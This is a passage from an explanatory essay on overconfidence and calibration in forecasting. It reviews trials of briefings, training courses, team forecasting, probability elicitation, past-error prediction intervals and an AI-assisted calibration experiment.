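An experiment on modellers could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of analysts to learn a model of oil prices and the other half to learn an equally accurate model of crop yields. All the analysts would then see both models' forecasts and past results, state probabilities for events in both subjects, and then choose between bets on those events and lotteries. Random assignment matters because modellers normally choose their own models and may trust them for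 good reasons.

If familiarity distorts belief, the analysts trained on oil should give the oil model's forecasts higher probabilities than the crop analysts do, and higher than the outcomes justify. If it creates only a preference, both groups should give similar probabilities, but the oil analysts should accept worse odds to bet on oil. They should do so whether they are betting that the price will be above or below $80, which a hidden belief about the price could not explain.

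The researchers could test the claim about doubts from outside the model with a bet that pays if something the model omits, such as an export ban, pushes the oil price out of the model's range. Each analyst would choose between this bet and a lottery with the same chance of winning that they had assigned to the bet. If analysts trained on the oil model turned down the bet more often than the others, that would be evidence that fluency in a model makes people less willing to bet on their doubts about it. A few weeks of training might have a weaker effect than a career.

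### The cost of too much doubt

A forecaster can also allow too much for model uncertainty. Suppose a model gives each of a series of events a 90% probability, and 90% of them happen. A forecaster who reports the model's figure gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). One who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is worthless, in which case the true probability would be 50%, will say 82% and score 0.096. One who always says 50% because the model might be flawed will score 0.25. Being 8 points too cautious worsens the score by as much as being 8 points too confident.

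The COVID-19 baseline model's 95% ranges contained the number of deaths 88% of the time, almost as often as the ensemble's, but the ensemble's error score was 39% lower. Although the baseline was well calibrated compared with the other models, a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare would have learned much less from it than from the ensemble.

Allowing for calculation errors can also obscure differences between rare risks. Suppose one hazard has a calculated probability of one in a billion and another has a probability ten times as high, one in 100 million. If an official adds one in a million to both in case the calculations are flawed, the totals differ by only about 1%, and the official can no longer tell which hazard deserves more attention.

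Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can rule out that it will cause a disaster. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works when there is no plausible way for the action to cause harm. It helps less with the many hazards for which someone can describe a mechanism but nobody can estimate its probability.

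Adding independent arguments is a better response, because it reduces the doubt instead of only acknowledging it. If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the earlier figures, this lowers the total risk from about one in a million to two in a billion. If a flaw in one argument means a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the total risk falls only to about one in ten million.

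Draper explains why forecasters can't avoid choosing among models simply by giving some weight to every possible one. Even for ten yes-or-no observations, specifying every possible probability model takes 1,023 separate numbers, and the observations are far too few to show which models are plausible. Draper suggests starting with a reasonable model and adding alternatives prompted by the data or the context. This keeps the forecast informative, but the forecaster still has to decide which alternatives to include.

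Past errors can help forecasters decide how much to widen their ranges. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* proposes using old errors in physics and in energy and population projections to do this. The approach works best when the future resembles the past. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026), researchers used a model's errors on other storms to set its 90% ranges for wind speed, and these ranges contained the actual speed 92% of the time. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the ranges contained it less than 90% of the time with every method the researchers tried, and they missed the largest changes in Hurricane Otis. The typical range was already 39 knots wide, and widening every range enough to cover a storm like Otis would make the forecasts less useful for other storms.

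## Trials of ways to reduce overconfidence

Several quick, cheap remedies have reduced overconfidence in trials. Most seem to work by making people less confident in general. This helps those who are too sure of themselves, but it does little to help them recognise which of their judgements to trust, and it can harm people who were already too cautious.

### A two-minute briefing

Friedman tested a briefing on overconfidence with some of the national security officials in his survey. He randomly chose 689 officials to read it before they began, while another 643 began without it. The briefing described earlier participants' overconfidence, showed a calibration curve, and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain of every judgement. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

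Those who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the control group (lower is better). The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation and very unlikely to be due to chance. The readers' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the control group. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this extra caution, with a margin of error from 65% to more than 100%.

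The officials would have gained more by going further. Suppose each answer moves towards 50% and keeps a fraction k of its original distance. The average Brier score is then

0.25 − 2kA + k²B

Here B is the average squared distance from 50%, and A measures how strongly the answers lean towards the truth. An average distance of 28 points means B is at least 0.078, and 0.1 is a reasonable guess. Given the control group's score, A is then about 0.03. The best k is A/B, or about 0.3, which would give a score of about 0.24. The officials who read the briefing kept about 0.8 of the distance. Friedman advises people who think something is likely to treat its chances as closer to 60% than 90%, which is close to the ideal.

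The officials answered the survey straight after reading the briefing and took it only once, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasts. They were real practitioners, but few of the questions would have been in any one official's specialism.

### A course for intelligence analysts

Becoming more cautious is different from getting better at knowing when you are right. Suppose someone says they are 90% sure of every answer in a quiz where half the questions are easy and half are hard. They get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for a Brier score of 0.25. If they learn to say 70% every time, their score improves to 0.21. If they learn to tell the questions apart, and say 90% on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones, it improves to 0.17. On a quiz with only easy questions, saying 70% every time would score 0.13, which is worse than the 0.09 they would get by saying 90%.

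Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), found signs that a commercial course mainly makes people more cautious. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the course, which lasts three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback. About a week before the course and usually within a few days after it, they answered questions about the populations of large cities. They judged 20 statements true or false, with 50% to 100% confidence, and for another 20 quantities they gave ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

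The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and much better after it. On the true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. The reported averages and test statistics imply roughly these figures:

| | Before the course | After the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% ranges that contained the true value | 38% | 74% |
| Average confidence, true-or-false questions | 70% | 62% |
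| Correct answers, true-or-false questions | 80% | 76% |

Analysts who had learned to judge their own accuracy should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions. Those who improved most on one task also did not tend to improve on the other, as they might have if they had acquired a general skill. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring their own judgement.

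The course's content may be responsible. It covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and it has trainees start with extremely wide ranges and imagine reasons why their answers are wrong. A course that gave equal attention to both errors might have a different effect.

The study had no control group, so some of the change could come from taking a similar test twice. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the large improvement in the ranges, because Kelly and Mandel matched the two sets of questions for difficulty or familiarity. Most analysts took the second test within five days of the course, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

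### Training and teams in the Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on how long the effects of training last comes from the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament, which the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three forecasting years of about nine months each. The questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date.

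The researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training covered how to use the frequency of similar past events, average several opinions, and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a quiz with feedback. The table shows people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely and how often that outcome occurred.

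| | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people who worked alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised the hit rate by 0.8, so greater caution accounts for more than half of the improvement. Untrained teams were more confident than untrained people working alone, but their hit rate exceeded that of the individuals by a larger margin, probably because team members learned something from each other. The reduction in overconfidence was statistically significant for training alone and for training combined with teamwork, but not for teamwork alone.

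Moore and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of training faded during the forecasting year, which was much longer than any of the other trials. But every forecaster also received regular Brier scores, which may have reinforced the training. Nobody knows whether the benefit of an hour's training would last as long in a job without such feedback.

Feedback alone does not seem to explain the good calibration. Even people who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, and they were well calibrated from the start. Forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues suspect that scoring and accountability mattered, but they varied neither, so they can't say how much. The remaining overconfidence was greatest at the top of the scale. Forecasters were right 84% of the time when they were completely certain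 and 90% of the time when they were 95% sure.

The forecasters were well educated, and 26% had doctorates, but the project did not choose them for their expertise on the questions. Moore and colleagues report that Tetlock's political experts had been overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 on long-range forecasts in their own field. Those experts answered different questions and had no comparable training, scoring or feedback, so it is unclear how much the tournament's methods would have helped them.

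### Assigning a probability to every range

Other researchers have changed how they ask for judgements instead of training the people who make them. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible answers to a question into ranges and asked people to give each range a probability, so that the probabilities added up to 100%. They hoped this would make people consider values they would otherwise overlook. To get a 90% interval, they started with the most likely range and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%.

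In their first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh estimated the city's high temperature a month ahead. The 90% ranges calculated from the probabilities participants gave contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for ranges participants stated directly. In a second experiment, with 116 online participants and temperatures in Washington, DC, the calculated ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the stated ranges.

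These improvements are large, but the evidence for them is narrow. In each experiment, people predicted the temperature in one city over a short period, so one unusual week could have changed everyone's results. The actual temperatures also varied by less than 10°F.

Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2022), raised the more basic objection that people who see a row of ranges may feel they should put some probability on most of them, including ones they consider impossible. The calculated range would then be wider even if they were just as sure of their best guess.

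Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some also gave a probability for every range of possible outcomes, and Hu and Simmons compared how confident each group was in its best guess. They expected the exercise to reduce confidence, but it usually increased it. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Those who gave a full set of probabilities put their chance of being within five points about 4 percentage points higher than those who only made a prediction. On average, participants were already too confident, as they estimated a 60.5% chance of being that close but were right 37.7% of the time.

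The increase seems to come from assigning the probabilities. In two studies of basketball predictions, people who only ticked the ranges they considered possible were not significantly more confident than the control group, but those who assigned probabilities raised their estimates by about 5 points. Most people put the bulk of the probability close to their original prediction, and seeing it there may have convinced them they were right.

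Hu and Simmons also found support for their objection to the earlier method. When people first ticked the ranges they considered possible and then assigned probabilities, more than 60% gave some probability to a range they had not ticked.

Both sets of results can be true, since Hu and Simmons also usually found that calculated 90% ranges were wider than directly stated ones. An engineer who needs a range for planning may be better off with the calculated one, whether or not the expert finds the values near its ends plausible. But if the same expert must then decide whether to act on their best guess, the exercise that produced the range may have made them more confident in that guess.

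Neither team tested experts. Haran and colleagues reported that people who had used their method later considered more values when stating ranges directly, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this in what they considered a cleaner test. So there is little reason to think the method changes how people make later judgements.

### Ranges from past forecast errors

Another option is to base the width of a range on past forecast errors, as researchers did for the wind speeds of tropical cyclones. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) argues for doing this with energy forecasts such as the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook*, which many organisations use for investment and policy decisions.

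Suppose an agency has made 19 ten-year forecasts of the oil price, and actual prices ranged from 40% below the forecast to 60% above it. If its new forecast is $80 a barrel, the same errors give a range of $48 to $128, without anyone having to judge how uncertain the forecast is. By the earlier formula for small samples, (n − 1)/(n + 1), this range has a 90% chance of containing the price, provided the old errors are independent and the new error comes from the same population.

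Those conditions are hard to meet. An agency that makes one ten-year forecast a year needs 28 years to see the results of 19 of them. Forecasts made in successive years cover mostly the same period, so a single price shock can affect ten in a row. The oil market may also have changed since the early forecasts. In *The Applicability of Empirical Prediction Intervals to Energy Forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues paid particular attention to such changes and suggested that the findings could apply to other fields with similar restrictions.

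*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tested forecasts against many more outcomes. It compared 95% ranges for deaths in 23 countries with the actual numbers from 2016 to 2018, which were not used to build the ranges.

| Source of the 95% ranges | Hit rate, all year | Hit rate, December to February | Hit rate, September to November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
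| Statistical model | 93% | 85% | 99% |
| Past errors, first method | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| Past errors, second method | 86% | 86% | 91% |

Over the whole year, the statistical model had the hit rate closest to 95%. But its ranges were too narrow in winter and too wide in autumn, and these faults partly cancelled out. The first method based on past errors was more consistent and did slightly better than the model on a score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width (0.346 against 0.365; lower is better).

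This test compared two kinds of calculation, so it does not show how much better ranges based on past errors would be than an expert's judgement. Such ranges have a clear advantage over a range from a single model because they take into account the occasions when the model was wrong, though not kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. The correction should keep working as long as forecasters use it and conditions stay similar, but it doesn't teach them about their own overconfidence.

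### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people can also learn better calibration by watching an AI system express doubt. In it, 300 people with no medical training looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

For the first 100 images, participants learned the right answer after each judgement. For the next 100, they saw an AI system's prediction instead. They then judged 180 images without help, for a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

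Everyone saw predictions from the same AI system, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because its developers had trained it on people's averaged probability judgements. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore usually close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

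Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration penalty in its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The other groups began at similar levels and hardly changed. The researchers also fitted a curve relating stated probabilities to actual frequencies. For the group that improved, a stated 90% corresponded to an actual frequency of roughly 68% at the start and roughly 77% at the end.

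As in the trials with officials and analysts, the improvement seems to have come from people becoming more cautious overall. All three groups became slightly, and similarly, better at identifying the cells. An exploratory analysis found no sign that people who saw probabilities had learned which cells were hard to classify.

The researchers call the result an alignment problem, because the probability that best describes the AI system is not the one people learn the most from. A system that is right 94% of the time should usually express high confidence, but a novice who is right about 70% of the time and already too confident learns nothing useful by copying it. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI system's help when it appeared more certain, so the display that most improves people's immediate decisions may be a poor way to train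 their judgement.

They propose keeping an AI system's accurate probability available and openly labelling any version adjusted for teaching, rather than secretly changing what the system reports. The adjustment would need to suit the learner, since a cautious display might make an underconfident person's judgements worse. The experiment used one task and no experts, in a single session with a median length of 48 minutes, so the lesson may not last or apply elsewhere.

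### Feelings of competence and willingness to bet

None of these trials was designed to change how competent people felt, but two measured something close to it. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were barely related to their accuracy or calibration. Kelly and Mandel found that, after the course, analysts tended to give slightly narrower population ranges for cities they knew better, and those ranges tended to contain the true figure less often. The correlations were small, but they suggest that a feeling of familiarity can still cause overconfidence after training.

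Only Hu and Simmons measured willingness to bet. In the football study, people could keep a 20-cent bonus or risk it for 40 cents if their prediction was within five points. Those who had assigned probabilities to every range were 7 percentage points more likely to bet than those who had only made a prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. At the actual success rate, the bet was worth about 15 cents, so taking it was usually a mistake. But someone who believed they had a 60% chance of winning would have valued it at 24 cents, so overconfidence could explain the bets without any special liking for football.

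The analysts' course taught with a betting exercise called the "equivalent bet test". Trainees imagine they can win $1,000 by betting either on their answer or on a spin of a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. They raise their stated confidence if they prefer to bet on their answer and lower it if they prefer the wheel, repeating this until they have no preference.

This is almost the same choice that Heath and Tversky offered, and their results suggest that it can distort the confidence people state. Someone who likes betting on football will state more confidence than they have, and someone who dislikes betting on an unfamiliar subject will state less. This might have added to the analysts' underconfidence about cities they hardly knew, though Kelly and Mandel did not test it.

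Trainees could check for the problem by repeating the test with a bet against their answer. If they like betting on the subject, the two probabilities will tend to add up to more than 100%, and if they dislike it, to less.
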